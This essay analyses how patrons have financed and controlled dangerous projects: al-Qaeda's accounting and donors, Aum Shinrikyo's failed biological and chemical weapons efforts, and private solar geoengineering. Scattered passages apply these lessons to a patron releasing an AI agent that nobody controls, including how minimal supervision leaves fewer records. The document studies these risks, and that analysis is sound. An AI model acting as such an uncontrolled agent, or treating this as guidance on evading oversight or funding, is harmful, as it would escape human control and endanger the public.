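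In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to Abu Khabab, an explosives expert, about money he owed the organisation. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy published the letter in *AFGP-2002-001111* (2013), a file of translated al-Qaeda correspondence. Abu Hafs had obtained 75,000 rupees (under $2,000, if they were Pakistani rupees) for Abu Khabab and his family to travel to Egypt. Abu Khabab had booked tickets for 40,000, kept the other 35,000 and given the accountant no voucher. Abu Hafs told him to hand over copies of the tickets and the rest of the money. He also complained about 3,000 rupees that Abu Khabab had added to his salary while on sick leave, reminded him that an air conditioner belonged to al-Qaeda, and ordered him to give back a car. Towards the end he mentioned Abu Khabab's oath of allegiance and the punishment for breaking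 it.

In another letter, Abu Khabab told Abu Hafs that his side had spent some of its own money to bring the family over, as the two men had agreed. Abu Hafs wrote in a note about a different payment that 19,500 rupees was all al-Qaeda had at the time, though American officials believed the organisation was living on $300 million.

The threat of punishment was probably weaker than it sounds, because Abu Khabab would have been hard to replace. He had a rare practical skill and ran his own camp, and other armed groups sent him trainees. One correspondent asked whether two men could take his course without paying, or what the lowest fee would be, so al-Qaeda was not his only source of income. Shapiro and Siegel describe a long feud between him and Abu Hafs that ended only when the US military killed Abu Hafs in 2001. Abu Hafs could see from the accounts how much was missing, but he still had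 to persuade an expert who could work elsewhere.

Al-Qaeda's paperwork may also have been partly habit. In the Los Angeles Times article *Al Qaeda crosses the Ts in 'terrorist'*, a British counter-terrorism official suggested that the group's Egyptian leaders had brought their country's bureaucratic habits with them. But habit cannot explain why such different groups kept such records too. Shapiro (2013), in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists*, notes that members of Italy's Red Brigades recalled spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks.

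Dismissing a member is also risky. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, emailed a cell in Yemen to scold it for sending only a summary of how it had spent $22,301, and the recipient quit. Another member, Jamal al-Fadl, stole from al-Qaeda, got caught, fled and offered himself to the US government as an informant.

Records have damaged some groups. In 1986 French police found a large store of papers belonging to ETA, the Basque separatist group, in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of raids. In the case of 9/11, records helped only after the attacks. An exchange office in Dubai had copied the work identity card of Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who sent the hijackers most of the money they received by transfer, and the copy helped the FBI identify him. Before the attacks, no bank had seen a reason to report any of the hijackers.

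Shapiro treats al-Qaeda, the organisation behind 9/11, as "the exception that proves the rule", according to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015). It could combine control with secrecy because it had a safe base in Afghanistan, which later groups have lacked. It paid the Taliban, who then ruled most of the country, for that base. 9/11 Commission staff estimated the payments at $10 million to $20 million a year, or between a third and two thirds of al-Qaeda's budget.

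A patron who didn't supervise an AI agent at all could leave fewer records, much as the Secret Six protected themselves by asking not to know Brown's plans. No al-Qaeda leader in these documents was willing to give up that much control, even over something as minor as an air conditioner.

### Attacks were cheap

The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* estimates that the attacks cost between $400,000 and $500,000. The hijackers spent more than $270,000 of this in the United States, mainly on flying lessons, travel and living expenses, and sent about $26,000 back to al-Qaeda in the days before the attacks. The estimate excludes the cost of the Afghan camps where al-Qaeda chose and trained the hijackers. The 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000, and the 2002 bombings in Bali cost about $20,000.

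Investigators could not find the original source of the money for 9/11. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, told interrogators that bin Laden had paid 85 to 95 percent of it from his personal wealth. The staff thought this almost certainly wrong if Mohammed meant inherited or business money, though he may have meant funds that bin Laden personally controlled. Even if the claim were true, bin Laden would have paid less than half of what he used to receive in a year.

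A moderately rich person could have paid for 9/11, so wealth was not what limited attacks of this kind. Al-Qaeda had a supply of men prepared to die, somewhere to train them, and leaders who could keep a plot going for two years, all of which most rich people lack. These figures cover attacks with existing technology and are a poor guide to the cost of developing something new, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to do with its chemical and biological weapons.

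One apparent exception is Ramzi Yousef, who led the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and said afterwards that he had been too short of money to build a bigger bomb. Shapiro and Siegel argue that local cells can run short while the organisation has plenty. In their model, leaders pass money to middlemen and can observe only whether an attack succeeds, so a middleman can keep some of the money and blame a failure on bad luck. The leaders stop funding attacks if their budget is tight enough and the middlemen are greedy enough. If the model is right, seizing a group's money may achieve little until its budget falls below a certain point, after which further losses do much more damage.

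### Staying in existence was expensive

The 9/11 attacks cost less than two percent of al-Qaeda's annual budget. The group spent the rest on the Taliban, training camps, salaries and propaganda, and sometimes on helping other armed groups. It had no reserve and spent money about as fast as it came in. Fund-raisers collected the money from individuals, mosques and charities, mostly during Ramadan, and some donors did not know where it was going.

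Al-Qaeda's funding was hard to cut off because it came from many donors. Saudi Arabia took away bin Laden's inheritance and Sudan took away his businesses, yet a CIA analysis found the group's income "steady and secure" on the eve of 9/11. An AI agent that depended on one patron, as Feltrinelli's group did, would lack that protection. But it could cost much less to keep going, since it would have no fighters to feed and no government to pay for shelter.

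Al-Qaeda's example shows that such an organisation can manage without a single large fortune, but it does not rule out one rich person supporting one. If bin Laden had really had $300 million to spend, he could have covered al-Qaeda's costs for ten years.

### Rich donors in the Gulf

Al-Qaeda depended on donations. Most of the donors were in the Gulf states, especially Saudi Arabia, and some were rich. The CIA knew fairly early that a loose network of wealthy individuals, businesses and financial institutions supported extremist activities. 9/11 Commission staff found no persuasive evidence that the Saudi government or its senior officials had knowingly funded al-Qaeda, but concluded that, at least until 9/11, the government had "turned a blind eye" to funding by prominent religious and business leaders.

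Nobody has established how much of al-Qaeda's money came from large gifts and how much from small ones. Even after the attacks, the CIA could not estimate the relative importance of any source of bin Laden's income. The evidence suggests that many donors together mattered more than bin Laden's own fortune, but it doesn't show that most of them gave small amounts. A few dozen rich men could have supplied a large part of the $30 million.

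The staff reported substantial evidence that many Gulf donors knew where their money was going and even wanted proof that the fund-raisers really worked for al-Qaeda. Like the backers of John Brown, these donors stayed at a distance and could stop paying. Mainstream Gulf donors generally turned away from bin Laden after the 1998 embassy bombings, and giving seems to have fallen again after al-Qaeda attacked Riyadh in 2003. But probably no single donor could have halted al-Qaeda by withdrawing, because so many others were still giving.

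## Aum Shinrikyo: what a rich sect could and could not buy

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make weapons that no private group had made before, unlike al-Qaeda, which attacked with existing technology. It had a lot of money and members with science degrees, and the police mostly left it alone for several years. In March 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground, far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

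*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest account of the sect's weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect between 2008 and 2012, several of them on death row. The prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the team could not record them. Two of the most important people were never interviewed, because Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, and Hideo Murai, who oversaw most of the weapons work, was stabbed to death a month after the Tokyo attack. Much of what we know about their mistakes comes from colleagues and rivals, who had reasons to blame them.

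### From preventing the end of the world to hastening it

Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, started the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. A year later he was predicting a worldwide catastrophe and presenting himself as the man who could prevent it. His method was peaceful at first. He taught that enough enlightened people would avert the disaster through their spiritual efforts. He set a target of 30,000 monks and nuns, but had 390 at the end of 1989.

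From 1988 Asahara spoke of saving only his own followers, and in 1989 he decided to bring Armageddon forward. Aum first put up 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990. Danzig and colleagues report that Asahara had decided in advance to treat defeat as a divine sign to go ahead with destruction. He received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He then told his followers that an international conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews was working against them, and that the unenlightened were not worth saving. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, in 1991 he insisted that Armageddon was inevitable and necessary to purify the world. He also came to teach that the United States would start it by going to war with Japan.

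Asahara also had a religious justification for killing. Under a doctrine he called *poa*, an enlightened person could kill someone who was building up bad karma, supposedly for the victim's own good. He preached it in April 1989, about two months after his followers had strangled a member who wanted to leave. He still wanted to keep control of events, and he expected to survive the catastrophe with his followers and take power in Japan.

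The authorities largely left Aum alone. In August 1989 Tokyo recognised it as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and legal protection from state interference. That November Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. There was an Aum badge in the family's flat, yet the police barely investigated the sect.

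### Where the money came from

Members who became monks or nuns gave the sect everything they owned. Others paid for courses and rituals, including one that cost thousands of dollars and involved drinking a small amount of Asahara's blood. Aum also ran restaurants and sold computers. Like bin Laden, Asahara could spend the money without asking anybody, although it came from other people.

Nobody has a reliable figure for what the sect owned. Published estimates range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion, and the higher figure spread after American Senate investigators used it in October 1995. These estimates include land and businesses, which are hard to turn into cash, so the sect's ready money was probably much smaller, at least in its early years. The 1990 election cost it about $7 million, which Danzig and colleagues describe as a serious but short-lived threat to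 its finances. After a court declared Aum bankrupt in 1996, victims received only about 40 percent of the roughly 3.8 billion yen (some $35 million) they were owed, although by then the sect had spent or lost a great deal.

Aum's largest project was a factory for the nerve agent sarin. The United Nations later estimated the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. That is three times the budget for one operation at OC4 on RAND's scale of attackers, the level of many state-sponsored groups. About 100 members eventually worked at the factory, which matches the OC4 headcount, but RAND assumes that those people have professional skills. Only one of the six leaders most involved in Aum's chemical and biological work was a chemist.

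### The biological programme

Asahara put Endo in charge of the biological programme, which worked with bacteria. Endo had studied at an agricultural and veterinary university, but his graduate research in Kyoto was on viruses.

In spring 1990 Endo's team tried to produce botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. They made hundreds of tonnes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks. One member slipped into a production tank and almost drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

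Endo turned to anthrax in 1992. He had obtained a harmless strain of the kind used in livestock vaccines. Two former leaders told Danzig's team that everyone involved knew this but believed Endo had made it dangerous by genetic engineering. Later analysis of a sample showed that he had not. In 1993 the sect released the material in Tokyo many times. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the 1995 attack.

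Both times, the sect began mass production before establishing that its weapon worked. It also refused to buy things it could easily have afforded. A European company would have needed two months to deliver a sprayer, so Asahara told his followers to build one, and it broke down repeatedly. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek, a weapons proliferation specialist who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, writes that Asahara eventually concluded that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government had such a plan.

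### The chemical programme

Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry from the University of Tsukuba, joined Aum as a monk in 1991. Murai set up a small laboratory for him in November 1992. By the following summer Tsuchiya had made 10 to 20 grams of sarin, relying mainly on published research. He told Danzig's team he had thought the sect needed the sarin to prepare for an attack by others.

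Murai then told Tsuchiya to make about 70 tonnes of sarin. Tsuchiya was reluctant, because he was a laboratory researcher and the order called for a factory. Aum built one anyway at its main compound near Mount Fuji, set up two front companies to buy what it needed, and kept people working on it day and night. The sect declared the factory finished in September 1993, but it never produced any sarin. The 2011 edition of the CNAS study reported a small output, but the 2012 edition withdrew that claim after further interviews. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who helped with the chemical work, blamed the failure on Murai and the plant's other manager, Kazuyoshi Takizawa, who he thought could not run a project of that size. The plant leaked seriously in July 1994, and the sect shut it that December.

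All the sarin that Aum used therefore came from laboratories. The sect's first attempts to use it, against the head of a rival religious organisation in late 1993, failed and nearly killed one of the attackers. In June 1994 a team released sarin in Matsumoto near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a dispute involving the sect. The judges survived, but eight other people died and about 200 were injured. (Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives seven deaths, because the eighth victim lived until 2008.) The local police focused their investigation on a resident who had weedkiller at home.

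Aum also tried to assassinate individuals with other chemicals, and at least one attempt succeeded. Japan's Ministry of Justice records that in December 1994 senior followers used the nerve agent VX to murder a company employee in Osaka whom Asahara had decided was a spy. Bleek's description of these attempts as "consistently without success" is therefore not quite right.

### Russia and the search for a nuclear weapon

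Aum began working in Russia in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and its Russian branch soon became its largest, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). In March 1992 Asahara flew there on a chartered plane with 300 followers. He met Vice-President Alexander Rutskoy, the parliamentary speaker Ruslan Khasbulatov and Oleg Lobov, who became secretary of Russia's Security Council.

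In Russia, the sect got a meeting with the vice-president and bought a surplus military helicopter, along with some assault rifles and equipment for making more in Japan. It is less clear whether Russians also helped it make sarin. An Aum leader testified in 1997 that the design of the sarin factory had come from a Russian source and that the sect had given Lobov 10 million yen, or roughly $80,000. Danzig and colleagues think Russian information may have helped with planning the factory, but they found no evidence that Tsuchiya's laboratory work depended on it. When the factory ran into trouble, Fumihiro Joyu, another senior member, tried and failed to recruit a Russian chemical engineer who had experience of making sarin, the kind of person who might have rescued the $30 million project.

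Aum's efforts to get a nuclear weapon failed. Asahara ordered his scientists to research nuclear weapons, according to Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* (2025). Kiyohide Hayakawa, who handled many of the sect's purchases, also looked into buying a nuclear weapon in the former Soviet Union. *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*, citing Japanese police and US Senate reports, says he received several offers, the lowest for $15 million. These offers are not evidence that the sellers had weapons, and nothing suggests that Aum bought one.

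In 1993 the sect acquired a remote sheep station of about 500,000 acres in Western Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. Asahara went there with 24 followers that September and stayed eight days. Customs officers seized some of the group's chemicals, and Endo and Nakagawa paid fines for bringing dangerous goods onto an aircraft. Australia refused visas for a second trip, and Aum sold the land a year later. Even if the sect had found uranium, it would have had no means of turning the ore into a bomb.

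Some of the other projects came from science fiction, which most of the male leaders had loved since childhood. They discussed plasma weapons and giant mirrors in space, and several members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes. Asahara took some of his ideas from television cartoons. Bleek notes that the sect tended to lose interest in a purchase or project once it became technically difficult.

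### The Tokyo attack

On January 1, 1995, a newspaper reported that traces linked to sarin had turned up near Aum's compound. Expecting a raid, the leaders ordered followers to destroy the sect's chemical weapons and hide the evidence, which took until the end of February. The police planned a raid for March 22 after fingerprints connected a member to a kidnapping. They could not have prosecuted Aum just for making sarin, because Japan had no law against producing poison gas.

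The leaders learned of the plan, and on March 18 they decided to attack subway trains that passed near Tokyo's police headquarters. Tsuchiya helped make a new supply from material that Nakagawa had secretly kept, but it was much less pure than the supply the sect had destroyed. Five members released it on the trains during the morning rush hour of March 20.

Thirteen people had died by the time the CNAS study appeared, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. Prosecutors initially listed 3,796 injured, and the figure later rose to 6,252. Danzig and colleagues point out that the larger figure consists mainly of people who applied for compensation, and that probably only a few hundred had severe physical injuries. Some survivors still had memory problems more than seven years later. Danzig and colleagues also judge that many more people would have died if Aum had still had its earlier stock. The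 police did not know what the sect was about to do, but they had forced it to act too early.

Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

### Why chemistry went further than biology

Danzig and colleagues accept that Tsuchiya's skill as a chemist and Endo's lack of skill as a biologist mattered, but they think biology would have been harder for Aum in any case. A trained chemist could learn most of what he needed from publications, whereas growing and keeping unfamiliar bacteria takes practice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the study, while a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe", as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

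The paper gives three further reasons. More people know how to run a chemical plant than a biological one. Chemical supplies have many legitimate uses, so buying them attracts less attention. And a chemist can quickly check whether a product is right, while biological results are slower and more ambiguous. Endo could keep blaming the sprayers for years because nobody could prove him wrong.

People who cannot tell what an attempt achieved gain little tacit knowledge from repeating it. Aum's biological team made dozens of releases and seems to have learned almost nothing from them.

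*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the classic study of tacit knowledge in weapons work, concerns a much richer organisation than Aum. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American nuclear laboratories, who described a kind of judgement that newcomers developed over years of working with experienced colleagues and that documents and computer programs did not contain. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without successors, the skill would have to be invented again. They also observed that most countries that built a bomb later took longer than the United States had in the Second World War, although they knew it could be done and some had help from spies. The comparison is imperfect, because few of those countries spent as heavily as the United States had.

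Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, puts more weight on management. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, with Aum's. She argues that the necessary skill belongs to teams more than to individuals, and that a programme loses it when secrecy keeps people from talking to each other, leaders interfere or staff keep changing. On this account, money helps only if skilled people can work together for long enough, which they could not do in Aum.

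Blaming a failure on missing tacit knowledge risks circular reasoning, because the claim is difficult to disprove afterwards. Tsuchiya is a better test because he succeeded. He had never made a weapon, but he had years of ordinary laboratory practice and needed only some months to learn the rest. Endo had a different kind of laboratory practice and never learned what he needed. The difficulty seems to depend on the gap between the skills people already have and the skills the project needs. The same would apply to a patron planning to buy AI skill, though the gap may be larger or smaller. Aum's chemistry gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's view that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge, but its biology gives none.

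### Loyal staff or competent staff

A private group that makes new weapons has to keep the work secret for a long time. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. Aum dealt with this by giving nearly all the sensitive work to people Asahara trusted completely. According to Bleek, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes, including the murders and the releases of chemicals and bacteria. Ordinary members worked in the factory and the laboratories, often without knowing what they were making.

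Asahara judged loyalty by religious effort. He awarded ranks to followers who completed long, painful exercises, and rank determined who gave orders. He also bound followers to him through crime. He always sent several of them to commit a murder so that they could watch each other, and those who took part had good reason to fear the police. After the murder of the Sakamoto family left Nakagawa depressed, Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa said he came out trusting Asahara.

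This mostly kept the secret, though there were exceptions. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the Sakamoto family's murderers, ran off with $1.5 million in 1990 and later demanded part of it in return for keeping quiet. Being an accomplice also gave him leverage over Asahara.

As a result, the wrong people were in charge. Endo owed his high position largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money, and he kept his programme through three years of failure. Tsuchiya, Aum's best scientist, was a junior member with almost no authority. Murai chose four people to help Tsuchiya make sarin: Nakagawa, Nakagawa's girlfriend, Murai's own wife and a bodyguard. Tsuchiya felt unable to refuse because all four ranked above him. By his account, Nakagawa later insisted on changing part of the process, which made the product worse. Tsuchiya complained to Murai in April 1994 and was severely reprimanded.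 Takizawa had also warned Murai, before one of the failed attacks of 1993, that the truck they were preparing would catch fire. Murai told him to carry on, and the truck caught fire.

Reports to Asahara were unreliable too. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please him, and he had no outside expert to check their claims. His followers shared his beliefs and would kill for him, but he still had a principal–agent problem because they were competing for his approval. Al-Qaeda's leaders could ask for receipts, but those would have shown Asahara only what Endo had spent, not whether the bacteria were harmless.

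Relying on so few people also made the weapons work easy to interrupt. In October 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and held them for about 50 days. The police did not know that Aum was preparing to make chemical weapons on the land, but the sect feared a raid and cleared everything away. The court cases and quarrels with neighbours that followed took still more time from the leaders who were supposed to be making the weapons.

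A government can advertise for specialists and choose among the applicants. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, yet it usually gave a task to the trusted insider whose background seemed closest to what was needed. Choosing from outside the inner circle would have brought in better people, but any of them might have gone to the police.

### Would a better-advised patron have succeeded?

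Researchers agree on most of these facts but draw different lessons from them. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that the sect's failure shows mass-casualty bioterrorism to be much harder than many had claimed, since Aum had impressive resources and highly motivated people but still did not get a usable biological weapon. He adds that cults may be the groups least suited to such work, because paranoia and fantasy impair scientific judgement. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) reach a similar conclusion about the nuclear and chemical projects, which they think suffered from fantastical thinking, ideological limits and capricious leadership.

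Danzig and colleagues are more worried. They describe a group that made absurd mistakes but kept correcting some of them. For the attack in Matsumoto, for instance, Aum used a better-designed truck than the one that had caught fire. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. In their view, the sect was improving until its own bad decisions and pressure from the police stopped it. Bleek also thinks that Aum's failures had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of biological weapons, and that later groups may be less inept.

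If Rosenau is right, a patron with as much money as Aum and better advice would avoid the silliest mistakes but would still need people who had done similar work before. Recruiting them would be slow and would risk exposure, so the most likely outcome is another expensive failure. If Danzig and colleagues are right, a patron with the same money who put competent people in charge and did not keep provoking the authorities would probably get much further than Aum did, at least in chemistry.

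The chemical laboratory is good evidence for the more worrying view, because one capable graduate with modest facilities produced a weapon that killed people. The factory is weaker evidence. Nakagawa was a doctor with no experience of industry, and the plant closed 15 months after its official completion without having made any sarin. The biological work shows hardly any sign of improvement, since the releases of 1993 were as harmless as those of 1990. Bleek thinks Aum faced several further obstacles to a successful biological attack, so overcoming any one of them would probably have made no difference. But the programme was so badly run that it is poor evidence of what a well-run one could do.

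Aum also had good advice. Takizawa warned that the truck would burn, and Tsuchiya objected to the 70-tonne target and to the change in his process. Their superiors overruled them because authority in the sect came from closeness to Asahara, whose followers took his orders as the will of God. When Danzig's team asked why Aum returned to weapons work in late 1992, Nakagawa said that everything had depended on Asahara's mood.

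This is a reason to doubt that many patrons would combine Asahara's beliefs with a sensible manager's habits. A belief extreme enough to satisfy the first of the five conditions may make the third, obtaining the skill, harder to meet. But the same belief kept Aum paying for weapons through five years of accidents and failures, when a patron who cared about value for money would probably have given up after the first failure.

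## The lone billionaire who cools the planet: a similar scenario tested

Since 2008, climate researchers have debated a scenario much like the release of an AI agent nobody controls. That year, in *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering*, the political scientist David Victor imagined a wealthy "self-appointed protector of the planet" who cools the Earth without asking anyone. He called this person "Greenfinger", after a James Bond villain. Nobody has tried to cool the whole planet, but specialists have worked out what it would take, and a few private groups have made much smaller attempts.

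Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles, most likely droplets formed from sulphur, about 20 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two after it erupted in 1991. The particles eventually fall out of the air, so lasting cooling would need a constant supply.

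### The case for taking Greenfinger seriously

The argument starts from cost. The law professor Edward Parson (2013), in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*, cites estimates of a few billion dollars a year to offset the warming expected this century. *Governance of Highly Decentralized Nonstate Actors*, a paper on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the first 15 years of a gradual programme at more than $30 billion, or about $2 billion a year, with higher costs later. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, estimate that a large programme would cost tens of billions of dollars a year and accept that the richest individuals might be able to pay for it. The estimates probably differ mainly because they assume different amounts of cooling. Victor himself expected the real cost to be higher than people thought, because anyone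 who sprayed particles would also need more expensive measures against the side effects.

A person with $100 billion could in theory spend $2 billion a year on cooling the planet for 50 years, but a government could freeze the money, as Saudi Arabia did with bin Laden's inheritance.

Greenfinger would also not need anyone's agreement. Cutting emissions takes contributions from many countries, each tempted to leave the cuts to others, whereas a single determined actor could cool the planet for everyone. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that the most overconfident of them will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. International law would do little to prevent it. Parson found in 2013 that no treaty meaningfully restricted cooling the planet in this way. A 1977 convention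 prohibits large-scale changes to the environment for hostile purposes but exempts peaceful ones.

Everyone would have to live with the effects. The particles could change rainfall patterns and delay the recovery of the ozone layer, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* If a programme stopped suddenly after several decades, the warming it had held back would arrive all at once.

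### What private actors have done

In July 2012 the American businessman Russ George took a ship into the Pacific off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia, and dumped about 100 tons of iron sulphate. Iron makes plankton grow, and the plankton take up carbon dioxide, some of which may sink with them when they die. A German-led scientific team had tested the idea near Antarctica in 2004 with several tons. The Haida village of Old Massett provided about 2.5 million Canadian dollars for George's project, hoping for more salmon and income from carbon credits, so he was not a Greenfinger spending his own fortune.

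Critics disagreed about whether George had broken international law. In 2008 the countries that regulate dumping at sea had declared that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate research, but Parson notes that the declaration was not binding. Canadian environmental officers investigated and searched the project's Vancouver offices in March 2013, eight months after the iron went into the water. Later that year the same countries adopted a binding restriction, but it had still not come into force after more than a decade.

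Make Sunsets, a two-person American company, has been launching weather balloons since 2022, each carrying about one kilogram of sulphur dioxide. It sells "cooling credits" to people who want to pay for the effect. Parson wrote in a November 2025 Legal Planet post, *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?*, that cooling the climate would take about a billion times as much sulphur every year as one balloon holds. The company admits that its flights have no significant effect on the climate.

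Governments reacted anyway. The company made its first launches in Mexico without official permission, and in January 2023 the Mexican environment ministry announced that it would ban such experiments. The company carried on in the United States, where in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its flights. Florida made weather modification and solar geoengineering a crime that year. The company was still operating in December 2026, when Kloosterman (2026) reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that it had 13 months of cash left.

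Stardust Solutions has far more money. Three Israeli physicists founded the company in 2023, and in October 2025 it announced a $60 million funding round. According to Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, that was the largest investment yet in a company of its kind and followed an earlier $15 million. Chris Sacca's venture firm Lowercarbon Capital led the round, and the other investors include the Agnelli family's holding company. Stardust is developing its own reflective particle and equipment to spread and monitor it. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that the company planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026.

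Stardust has kept the particle secret, so outside scientists cannot check its claim that the material is safer than sulphur. Parson's post also reports that the company hired a lobbying firm that failed to make a required disclosure. Stardust had not yet deployed anything, so governments had little to respond to. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity discourages large interventions but, as IO+ points out, does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research. Stardust wants governments as customers, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Even with $75 million, it plans to leave the aircraft and the decision to use them to states.

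People who asked for permission have often done less than people who didn't. Bill Gates and others backed a Harvard project that planned to release between 100 grams and a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon. Make Sunsets sends up that much material with one or two balloons. The Harvard project moved from Arizona to Sweden, where the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. The Swedish space agency called off the flight, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024 without releasing any dust. The difference was that the Harvard team had an advisory committee and a partner who could refuse, while Make Sunsets launched without asking permission.

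Most private money in geoengineering still goes to research and persuasion. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, where more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### What Greenfinger could not buy

Parson accepts that the technology is cheap but thinks that people who worry about billionaires are wrong to focus on cost. To change the climate, aircraft or ships would have to deliver large amounts of material from bases and ports year after year. Other countries would see this equipment, and some could destroy it. Anyone acting alone would therefore need to control territory and have enough military strength to deter an attack. Parson concludes that this rules out "megalomaniac billionaires, terrorist groups, or apocalyptic cults",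 as well as most countries, and leaves probably fewer than a dozen major powers.

In his account, the number of capable actors depends on how strongly everyone else objects. A programme that other countries tolerate needs no armed protection, but if several powerful states think it threatens them, hardly anyone can carry it out.

Horton and colleagues worked through a specific case in which somebody makes the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. They consider this reckless and chose it because some influential commentators were discussing something similar. Besides money, they list several requirements:

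- **Aircraft.** The programme would have to lift between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, which would take somewhere between just under a hundred and several hundred specially designed planes. No suitable plane exists. (Parson had thought one or two hundred transport aircraft could do a crude version of the job.)
- **Engines.** They would have to keep running in very thin air under heavy loads, and only a handful of companies could design them.
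- **Airbases.** The planes would need secure access to bases in the tropics or subtropics, both north and south of the equator.
- **A government's consent.** Aircraft manufacturers depend so heavily on their home governments that they would not take on a project those governments opposed.
- **Power.** Whoever was in charge would have to withstand economic, political and military pressure from other countries.

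In their view, ten states could meet the technical requirements: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Only the United States and China could also go ahead against strong opposition. India's large pharmaceutical industry, for example, relies on Chinese ingredients, which China could cut off at little cost to itself. A footnote on Greenfinger argues that even a privately owned aircraft manufacturer would ultimately answer to its government. The Centre for Future Generations likewise considers sustained deployment by one individual highly unlikely, partly because it would need at least tacit government approval.

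The reasoning is persuasive for a programme of that size, but the historical evidence behind it is mixed. Horton and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and continued such tests until 1974 and 1980, so the superpowers got what they wanted only after 11 and 17 years. Both holdouts were nuclear-armed states, and a private person would be much easier to stop.

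Another of their cases is closer to an irreversible release. In 1961 the US military tried to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers protested, and the Soviet Union later threatened to destroy any further experiment. The first attempt failed, but a second succeeded in May 1963. Nobody could have collected the needles afterwards, although most were due to burn up within a few years. A single launch was enough, so opponents had no continuing operation to attack. The case suggests that the rebuttal of Greenfinger depends heavily on the fact that cooling the planet would take years of flights.

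Horton and colleagues also say that their conclusion may not apply if somebody invents a new way of reaching the stratosphere, and that being able to start a small programme may matter more than being able to finish a large one. A small deployment might not alarm the superpowers, but it could change what other governments are willing to do. Horton and colleagues suggest that more countries could manage a deployment of this size, but do not extend the point to individuals.

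### Thousands of balloons instead of a fleet

*Governance of Highly Decentralized Nonstate Actors* agrees that one private person is an unrealistic candidate but proposes a variant that needs no aircraft or airfields. Hobbyists can buy a balloon for $25 to $50 that lifts five to ten kilograms above 20 kilometres. Many people could each launch some, using a website that lists when and where to do it. Governments would find this as hard to suppress as the drug trade, and some might not want to suppress it. A patron could pay for the website and the balloons.

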